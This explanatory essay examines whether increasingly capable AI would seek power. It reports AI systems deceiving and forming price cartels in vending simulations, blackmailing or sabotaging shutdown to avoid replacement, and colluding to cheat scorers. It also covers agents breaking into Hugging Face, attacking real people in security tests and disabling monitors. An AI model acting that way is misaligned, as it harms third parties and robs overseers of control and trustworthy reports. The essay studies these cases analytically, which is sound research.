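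Human writing also contains plenty of ambition and cruelty. David, after all, puts his own career first. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. They advise developers to treat the assistant well whether or not it is conscious, because a model may portray a mistreated assistant as resentful. Stories about AI can also do harm. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 complete a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, an idea it probably got from writing about AI takeovers.

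In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this research to argue that AI systems won't inevitably seek power. He thinks the theory that power-seeking is inevitable assumes an AI pursuing one narrow goal, whereas real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives. But he worries about some of those motives. A model might have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind. It might also take a moral idea too far and decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals.

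In one Anthropic experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to. It then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded it was a bad person. Amodei says the company solved this by telling the model it was welcome to cheat because doing so would help the developers understand the tasks.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* defended him. His criticism applies to imaginary machines like the one that wants only titanium cubes. But Soares's argument about reflection starts with a messy mix of motives, so showing that models have many motives doesn't answer it.

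It's also unclear whether the assistant's character is all there is to the system. The model might be like a computer running a simulation, with no aims of its own, or like an actor who plays a kind character for reasons that have nothing to do with kindness. Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude prefers and a harmful one. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The bias held across many versions of the test, while the version of the model without later training usually gave the two results about equal odds. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. A pure simulation wouldn't be expected to do this, but Marks and colleagues don't think it settles the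 question.

Anthropic sells such assistants, so it has an interest in this account being true, although neither Amodei nor the researchers claim that it makes AI safe. Even a faithful copy of human character would include people's weakness for power, and a superintelligence that behaved like a typical leader in the Swiss experiment would be alarming.

### Whether learning from results would make machines ruthless

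The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that today's language models get some restraint from imitating people, but he doesn't expect it to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he says he thinks there are only two ways, in practice, that a machine could do something very impressive, such as founding and running an innovative company for years. It could imitate people who know how to do it, in which case it will tend to copy their restraint too. Or it could search for actions that achieve its goals, in which case it will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent that. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to need this kind of search, because imitation can't take a machine far beyond what people already know.

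Byrnes uses "ruthless" to mean willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it reach its goal, and indifferent to who lives or dies. Searching for results can make a harmless goal dangerous. A system whose goal is to make a person happy may find that forcibly drugging him is the surest method. If its designers try to teach it that lying is bad, it may learn only that getting caught is bad.

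Programs that learn from results have a long record of exploiting badly written goals, like the program that turned over the red block instead of stacking it. People also choose actions for their results, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and says this is because evolution gave people social instincts. His claim therefore depends on nobody knowing how to give a machine something equivalent.

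Several readers suggested that developers could start with a system that imitates people and then train it on results, so that it gets better at pursuing goals but keeps humanlike ones. It might resemble a scientist who works hard for a discovery but won't poison volunteers to get it. One reader thought this had a better than even chance of working if developers kept training the system's character as it learned. That reader also doubted that imitation and training on results are the only two options, since people learn a lot just from being surprised.

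Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and invent whole new sciences, as humans have since the Stone Age. With no new human writing to learn from, the models would need another way to decide which ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to depend on whether the ideas worked. What they learned from results would gradually replace what they had first learned from people.

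Suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of what a system has learned with new material. If all the new material is about getting results, the share that came from people falls to about 8% after 50 rounds and 0.6% after 100. If developers make a fifth of the new material about good character, the share that comes from people or character training never falls below 20%. But its influence on behaviour needn't match its share of the training, and the character training might be overridden whenever it conflicts with getting results.

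The evidence on how much reinforcement learning changes a language model is mixed, and most of it is about abilities rather than values. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn secret codes that were rare in their original training data, which suggests that later training mainly brings out what a model has already learned. In another study, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Other programs have become superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples.

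During 2025, companies greatly expanded the later stages of training. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account did not become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave, but they did not measure this. They think much larger amounts of such training could weaken the human influence.

Amodei's story about cheating is more direct evidence about values. Reinforcement learning changed Claude's character for the worse, but the change looked like one humanlike character replacing another, and different instructions prevented it. We wouldn't expect that if reinforcement learning simply removed all human traits. This isn't very reassuring, though, because a system with the character of an evil person could be as dangerous as one with no human traits.

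Byrnes's claim that imitation can't produce superintelligence is harder to test. One reader objected that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would invent things too. Byrnes answered that language models are better at imitating what a person knows than how a person learns. If a model were trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, he predicts that it would pick up the mathematics and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not the ability to invent a new branch by itself.

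Byrnes also believes that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. The same reader pointed out that companies now use much more reinforcement learning, so the studies behind this belief may be out of date. In that case, the mixture Byrnes worries about already exists, and researchers can study what it does to a system's values. His argument is most convincing for a system that learns from results for a very long time without human input, and less so for one whose developers keep checking and training its character.

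### Hinton's proposal of maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, wants developers to give machines something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two goals, staying alive and getting more control, according to Fortune (2025). He doesn't think people can stay safe by dominating machines cleverer than themselves. He called a baby and its mother the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports his view that an AI will replace him if it doesn't parent him.

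A mother and her baby aren't really the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, since the politicians in LeCun's example are in charge of staff who are cleverer than they are. But staff have salaries to lose, whereas most mothers would look after their babies even if nobody could punish them for stopping. Hinton is looking for a kind of restraint that could survive a large increase in a machine's power.

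He also has an answer to the worry about reflection. Palmer quotes him as saying that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is much like the shard theorist's reply to Soares and has the same weakness, which is that the instinct must already be strong when the machine becomes able to change itself. "Most" may not be enough either, because if one AI mother dropped the instinct, the others would have to be able to stop her.

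The larger problem is that maternal instinct is the result Hinton wants rather than a method for getting it. In animals, the instinct depends on hormones and on cues such as a baby's cry. Those cues can mislead badly, as when birds raise cuckoo chicks. A machine that responded to signs of human need might prefer something that gave stronger signs than people do. Maternal love is also partial. A woman who would die for her own baby may feel much less for a stranger's, so developers would have to decide which people the AI should care about most.

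A baby also has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Good parents accept this because children grow up. If the machines kept getting cleverer, people might never seem ready to make their own decisions.

### Whether competition would favour selfish machines

Even if some developers build caring machines, competition might favour uncaring ones. Dan Hendrycks, who sees the AI race as a form of natural selection, expects the winning agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) presents a reply, developed with Simon Friederich, that builds on the comparison between AI and domesticated dogs.

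Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. Boudry agrees that AI systems meet these conditions. Companies offer different models, base new versions on old ones, and drop the less successful ones. But these conditions can be met whether the selection is blind or done by people. Boudry thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that people who choose between AI systems can select against it.

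Suppose 1% of the AI agents in an industry break rules when doing so is profitable, and with each new generation their numbers grow 50% faster than those of the honest agents. After 12 generations, they will make up about 57% of all agents. If fines and lost customers instead make their numbers grow 20% more slowly than those of the honest agents, they will have almost disappeared by then. Competition can therefore favor either kind of agent, depending on what customers and governments reward.

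Boudry is optimistic about this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. He argues that even hostile governments want weapons that obey them, so they have no reason to build machines that might turn on their makers.

However, a customer may never find out that an AI has deceived him, whereas passengers do find out about plane crashes. Customers may also benefit from an AI's bad behaviour. A company might welcome a system that lies to its suppliers, so customer choice won't protect the suppliers unless courts or regulators make lying expensive.

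Boudry accepts part of Hendrycks's argument. He thinks superintelligent AIs could well come to want dominance if they competed freely and the most ruthless ones survived and reproduced. He sees no sign of this yet, because people still select which AIs are reproduced. That reassurance would not apply to an AI that escaped and copied itself without permission, like a feral animal breeding outside human control.

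### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Soares and another AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, disagree about how likely training is to leave an AI with only slight concern for people, and whether that concern would save anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to people would kill them, both to use the energy in living things and to prevent people from building another superintelligence to compete with it.

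Christiano replied that killing people would gain the AI very little, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting nature, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks minds with messy preferences could easily care that much about the civilization that created them. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Soares thinks it much less likely than Christiano does that AIs would care about people in a way that would help.

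The two also draw different lessons from the evolution of human kindness. Soares thinks it looks like an accident because it depended on so many details. Christiano argues that if many separate things made people kinder, other minds will probably have some sources of kindness too. AI systems, for instance, learn from human writing, and developers reward them for seeming kind. If there were ten independent sources of kindness, each with a 20% chance of appearing in a new mind, at least one would appear 89% of the time. But the sources may not be independent, since one deep difference between machines and people, such as a lack of anything like empathy, could remove several at once.

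Christiano found one opposing argument persuasive. The argument is that evolution made people kind before they were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI systems after they become clever. He agrees that kindness will eventually disappear if it often reduces a system's reward during training.

Soares thinks an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humanity, but not in a way that would leave actual people alone. Someone who loves nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI might likewise replace people with an improved version, or grant wishes so literally that most people ruined their lives. Christiano answered that a kind agent would notice if the people it was helping hated the help, and would try something else. During their exchange, Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, accepting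 at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep people around and alter them to suit itself rather than kill them.

Suppose an AI would give up as much as a millionth of its resources to let people live freely. If sparing them takes only a billionth, that is a thousandth of what it would be willing to give up. But if it could use the same resources to build its own improved humans, and liked them twice as much, it might build those instead.

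Sparing people could also require an AI to give up a lot. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover is a war between AIs, in which even a delay of a few days could matter. If protecting people let a rival take 1% of everything the AI hoped to own, the AI would lose 10,000 times what it was willing to give up for them. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no other reliable way to defeat them. Some AIs might dislike people slightly, or want to turn the whole Earth into a data centre.

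Christiano doesn't find his own argument very reassuring. He says the risk of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10% or 90%. He also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilization of its own, and an AI that cared only enough to keep people alive might not allow that.

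## How AI systems have behaved so far

Soares and Christiano disagreed about a superintelligence that nobody has built. Studying existing AI systems can't settle their disagreement, but it can help show whether systems become more restrained, less restrained or neither as they become more capable. Researchers have tested how these systems share money, run imaginary businesses and respond to the prospect of being replaced. In July 2026, some of them also attacked real organisations.

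When an AI system takes something it shouldn't, there are at least four possible explanations. If it wants power for its own sake, we would expect it to take control even when that doesn't help with its task, and to try to keep control afterwards. If it is using power as a means to a task, we would expect it to lose interest once the task no longer requires power. If it is imitating human stories, changing the plot should change its behaviour even when it has just as much to gain. If it has misunderstood its instructions or its situation, clearer information should correct the mistake. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

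### Games about sharing

In a public goods game, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a common fund, without knowing what the others will do. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally among the four, so each contribution gives every player 50 points, including the one who made it.

| Other players who contribute | Points for a player who contributes | Points for a player who keeps |
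|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Keeping the points always leaves a player 50 better off. But if all four keep them, each ends up with 100 instead of 200.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had each language model play a single round of this game 100 times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, contributed 96 times. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model designed to work through intermediate steps before answering, contributed only 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed 100 times, and its reasoning version contributed twice. DeepSeek's standard model contributed 23 times, and its reasoning model never did. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, contributing 99 times normally and 93 times when it reasoned at length.

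Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason more. When it had to write out five or six steps before choosing, its contributions fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect. This is better evidence that reasoning itself reduced contributions than a comparison between two models, which can differ in many other ways.

The selfish strategy left groups worse off in the long run. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players rose.

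In another game, the models could punish a player who had taken points from somebody else, at a small loss to themselves. GPT-4o did so 98 times in 100 and o1 only 59 times. o1 was less generous than GPT-4o but also less inclined to interfere with others, which isn't much like a drive to dominate.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. The instructions didn't tell them what to aim for. A player counted as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while the four models without built-in reasoning never did. The newer o3-mini free-rode 7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium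 and 30% at high.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games. All the recent models nearly always refused to cooperate when they played only once, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and in a single game like the one above, the way to do that is to keep them. The newer models were following a selfish instruction more accurately, so this result is weak evidence of what they would do without it.

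Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules to reward cooperation. On a scale from 0 (everybody is selfish) to 1 (everybody cooperates), the models scored 0.07 in the ordinary games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when they could make contracts that set payments for particular choices. The researchers then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. This eliminated the little cooperation there was under the ordinary rules, but made cooperation almost universal when contracts were allowed. Boudry's point that competition can favour either kind of machine seems to hold here.

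*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over time, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's models became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time and its more capable ones about 70%. The three companies' models did not all move in the same direction, which suggests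 that greater ability does not make every model more selfish or every model kinder.

Similar rates of cooperation can also have different causes. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, as if it had cooperated only to avoid retaliation. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may simply not tend to work backwards from the last round.

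*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) reports that three of the newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with partners who tried to exploit them. These models mostly return the treatment they get, so they don't seem selfish or generous in general.

Small changes to an experiment can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B model cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemmas when it could see one past round, but in only 25% when it could see 80. Meta's Llama 3.3 always cooperated, however much history it saw. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models were told how similar the other players were to them, a test relevant to the worry that copies of an AI would work together. In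 a public goods game, Gemini cooperated at high rates once the similarity reached 60%, but Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

None of these games can reveal a wish for power, because they offer money but no control over anyone. They also do little to distinguish a selfish aim from imitation. Many economics textbooks explain that defecting is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that reasons step by step may be reproducing the textbook answer. A game with the same payoffs but an unfamiliar story would distinguish the two better.

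Plain error is easier to isolate when a model loses nothing by helping others, as in the task used in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). Ten copies of a model each hold some pieces of information and need pieces that the others hold. They can request and send as many as they like, and senders keep what they send. They are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of what perfect players would have, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general ability didn't predict success.

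To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had software do half of the work. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and finish its tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 withheld information, although it gained nothing by doing so. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this.

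The results for o3-mini don't fit so well. In ordinary runs, it answered about 95% of the requests it got, but when software made the requests, its group achieved only 17% of the maximum. A model that simply tended to withhold information should have done so in both cases. Perhaps the many automatic requests led it to make mistakes, in which case some of the apparent withholding is error after all. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of the models that withheld information, which suggests that whatever made them withhold it was weak.

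In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent students learned to cooperate because it earned them more. In similar games, some early reasoning models failed to cooperate even when all of them would have earned more by doing so. Later reasoning models seem to behave more like those students.

### Running a business for profit

A simulated business gives an AI more room to seek control. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, haggles with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles refund requests from customers. Its only score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

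Claude models have done well at running simulated vending machine businesses, but they have also behaved badly. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, three of them (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about having paid refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when a rival machine ran out of them.

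Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still fixed prices, but less often, and Andon Labs saw none of the other misconduct. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, released the following month, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The model also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price.

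The next model, Claude Opus 5, set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Running alone, it turned $500 into an average of about $11,200. In a contest on 24 July, it finished with about $7,000, compared with $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Japanese news site TechFeed, which gives these figures, notes that Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models.

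The two findings don't have to conflict. Anthropic looked at a wide range of situations, while Andon Labs looked at one in which only money counts. A model could behave differently in that situation than in most others, just as a salesman can be honest with his family but not with his customers.

The instructions explain part of the result. Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance, and honesty did not raise its score. TechRadar adds that the model showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, where no customer could really lose money. This may also have affected its behaviour, since many decent people will betray their friends in a board game.

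But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because other models had the same aim and behaved differently. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a digest of the company's findings, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive version without deceiving anyone, and that misconduct didn't bring better results. The task didn't force the Claude models into dishonesty, so something in their training made them more inclined to it.

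The most obvious example of power-seeking is Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a customer who relied on it for stock. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and in the same sentence described this as an opportunity to profit. This is consistent with seeking control as a means to its task, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always drive its behaviour. A better test would let the model choose between controlling the competitor and ending with more money. If it chose control, that would be hard to explain without some desire for power.

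A simple mistake doesn't explain this plan well, since Fable 5 described what it was doing and why. Imitation is harder to rule out, because novels, films and business histories are full of ruthless tycoons, and a model told to get rich at any cost might play one. Even if the model was only playing a role, the same behavior in a real company would cost suppliers just as much money.

### Threats of replacement

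Experimenters have also tested whether models will act to avoid being shut down. The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. A model managing a fictional company's email is given emails showing that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

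The researchers built the scene so that blackmail was almost the only way out, and they left the evidence of the affair where the model would find it. The setup also resembles the plot of a thriller, in which blackmail is the expected next step. A high rate of blackmail in this scene is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do it in an ordinary office, where there are usually other options and no secret to exploit.

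Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with about 7% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against treating the blackmail purely as play-acting, since a model that was play-acting might have blackmailed more often when it suspected a test. But a model that can identify a test may also be able to identify what the testers hope to see, so its good behaviour in that case is weak evidence of restraint.

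In another experiment, the research group Palisade gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions said to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the model had received two conflicting instructions and guessed wrongly which mattered more. When they told it plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, o3 complied every time.

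This experiment distinguishes between explanations better than the blackmail test does. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted shutdown despite the clearer wording. Confusion about the instructions and a habit of removing obstacles to finishing a task each explain o3's behaviour at least as well as a wish to survive does. The experiment can't separate the confusion from the habit, because saying that the shutdown comes first both clears up the confusion and changes the task.

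Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail in such tests. But its outputs mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than earlier models' outputs did, so the company couldn't be sure how much of the improvement was real.

### Attacks on real organisations

Real incidents have no artificial plot, although the main ones of 2026 also began in tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' computer security skills. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

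About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been sharing a message board without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their messages discussed challenges they couldn't solve honestly and how to trick the automatic scorer into giving them a pass. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the attack grew out of this work and that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

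The agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, because access looked useful for their scores, and the investigators didn't describe any wider ambition. Of the four explanations, power as a means to a task fits best. Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in, even if the agents only wanted higher scores.

Error may partly explain the agents' behaviour. The investigators also wrote that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers, and breaking into a real company to pass a test was a poor choice. But the agents had enough information to see that something was wrong. One of them looked at what another was doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. So ignorance can't fully explain why 700 agents joined in.

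The agents may also have copied each other. A language model tends to continue whatever it has been reading, so an agent that reads hundreds of messages about a shared project may carry on with the project. It would then be imitating other machines, not old stories about robot uprisings. Rerunning the same agents without the message board would show how much the copying mattered.

The incident is also a reason not to read too much into the sharing games. Models that often failed to cooperate over a few points did cooperate, in the hundreds, when each could benefit from what the others had learned about the scorer. This makes the worry about copies of a machine working together look more plausible.

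Redwood Research says that nearly all the investigation's data came from 7 to 13 July, and that OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI has said that agents were already using such message boards in training in May, but the investigators didn't examine that use. This could matter a lot, because if agents that shared tips got higher scores in training, the training would have strengthened the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

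A second incident came to light a few weeks later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had run agents through a computer security challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it contained the problem within about an hour of finding it.

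Scientific American reports that the agents contacted real people with malicious files and tried to get a software project to accept harmful code. The project's maintainer rejected the code. The institute called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. Simon Willison's blog (2026) quotes the institute's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, did no real harm.

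Seven models took part. Mythos 5 took 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, but comparing how dangerous they are also requires knowing how many runs each model had and how many actions came from a single run. The institute found no such actions in 112 of the 122 runs. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, and neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in the form they tested, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. GPT-5.6 Sol had its safeguards against misuse switched off.

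An agent in a security exercise is assigned to break into things, so it could have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. It might equally have known that the person was real and gone ahead because it wanted to finish the challenge. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Telling the agents beforehand which targets were real and off limits, and then counting again, would help distinguish the two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day, so the problem isn't limited to the institute's set-up.

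In September the institute published results comparing two generations of OpenAI models, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. In a full simulation, with safeguards against misuse again switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

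This is the best single piece of evidence that more capable systems show less restraint, but a model has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, so the higher completion rate could reflect greater ability instead. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Their completion rates would be about 6% and 29%, even though they showed equal restraint. Counting attempts as well as successes would show whether the models differ in restraint.

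### Ordinary use and newer versions

Most people who use AI agents never see anything like this. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarizes METR's May 2026 review of the risks from agents at several large developers. It says no company had found clear evidence of an AI seeking power over the long term in actual use. This is the strongest evidence against a wish for power, since such a wish should appear in many kinds of work, not only in contests and security tests.

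But it depends on the companies being able to notice. According to the same summary, testers found simple ways to disable the software that watches the agents. An agent that lies about one task would also be much easier to spot than an agent that waits.

Smaller kinds of misconduct are not rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' wishes, left their test environments or faked results. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its authority and deceived somebody. At least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

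Some of this clearly wasn't a mistake. Researchers who examined activity inside a model found patterns that they associate with strategic manipulation and with cleaning up to avoid detection. An agent that has misread its instructions has no reason to hide what it did. The summary attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, and a model that was rewarded for cheating in training may cheat again without wanting power.

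Developers have also made some systems better behaved. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests, but easier to mislead with hostile instructions hidden in material it read. After reviewing Anthropic's evidence in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi judged that the model's honesty had improved considerably, especially when it worked as an agent. Andon Labs, which had no stake in the model's reputation, found the same improvement in its vending tests.

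Opus 4.8 also made less money than its predecessor, but this doesn't necessarily mean that honesty lowers profits or that competition will remove it. Andon Labs offers another possible reason, which is that at its highest setting the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as before, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often and may have lost track of things. GPT-5.5's honest win over Opus 4.7 also suggests that a model doesn't have to cheat to do well.

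In the evidence so far, more capable models are not consistently more or less restrained. Early reasoning models were less generous than their predecessors, but Google's and Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more than their weaker ones. Claude's conduct in business improved with Opus 4.8 and got worse again with Fable 5, within about a month. How a company trains a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is. Capability does determine how much damage a lapse can do. GPT-4o, for example, could play a public goods game selfishly but wasn't capable of breaking into Hugging Face.

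METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data. Researchers could then replay an incident and change one thing at a time. If the misconduct stopped when they made the instructions clearer, the most likely cause would be error. If it stopped when they removed the reward for a high score, the agent was probably using power as a means. If it stopped when they described the same situation in unfamiliar terms, the agent was probably imitating. An agent that kept taking control despite all three changes would be the first good evidence of a machine that wants power for its own sake.

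## When evidence about humans supports a prediction about machines

Researchers can replay an incident involving an existing AI agent and change one condition at a time. Nobody can do that with a superintelligence, so people usually predict how one would behave by comparing it with something they know, such as a mathematician, a conqueror or the human species. Philosophers of science have studied when to rely on such comparisons.

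### What makes an analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But Reid didn't know whether any of these similarities had much to do with life.

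Some similarities count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is a reason to think simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica then than it is now. But microbes were more likely to live on Mars then, because freezing temperatures make life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an analogy supports a prediction only if the known similarities are causally connected to the predicted feature and the two cases do not differ in anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning, and he proposed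 an experiment to check. His guess was reasonable even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal.

The philosopher Paul Bartha has a more flexible test. The shared features must be clearly connected to the predicted one in the familiar case, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. Surface likeness matters much less. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) points out that the same system of relations can hold between things that look nothing alike. So the fact that computers contain chips instead of neurons is not enough to rule out a comparison with people.

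An analogy can even give certainty if we know everything that determines the feature we want to predict, an idea Stuart Russell worked on with Todd Davies. If a used car's value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, two cars that match on all six are worth the same to that buyer. Nobody has a complete list of what determines temperament, even in people.

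By itself, an analogy can usually show only that an idea deserves testing. In 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine was known to do. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. Researchers confirmed this only by testing it on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people.

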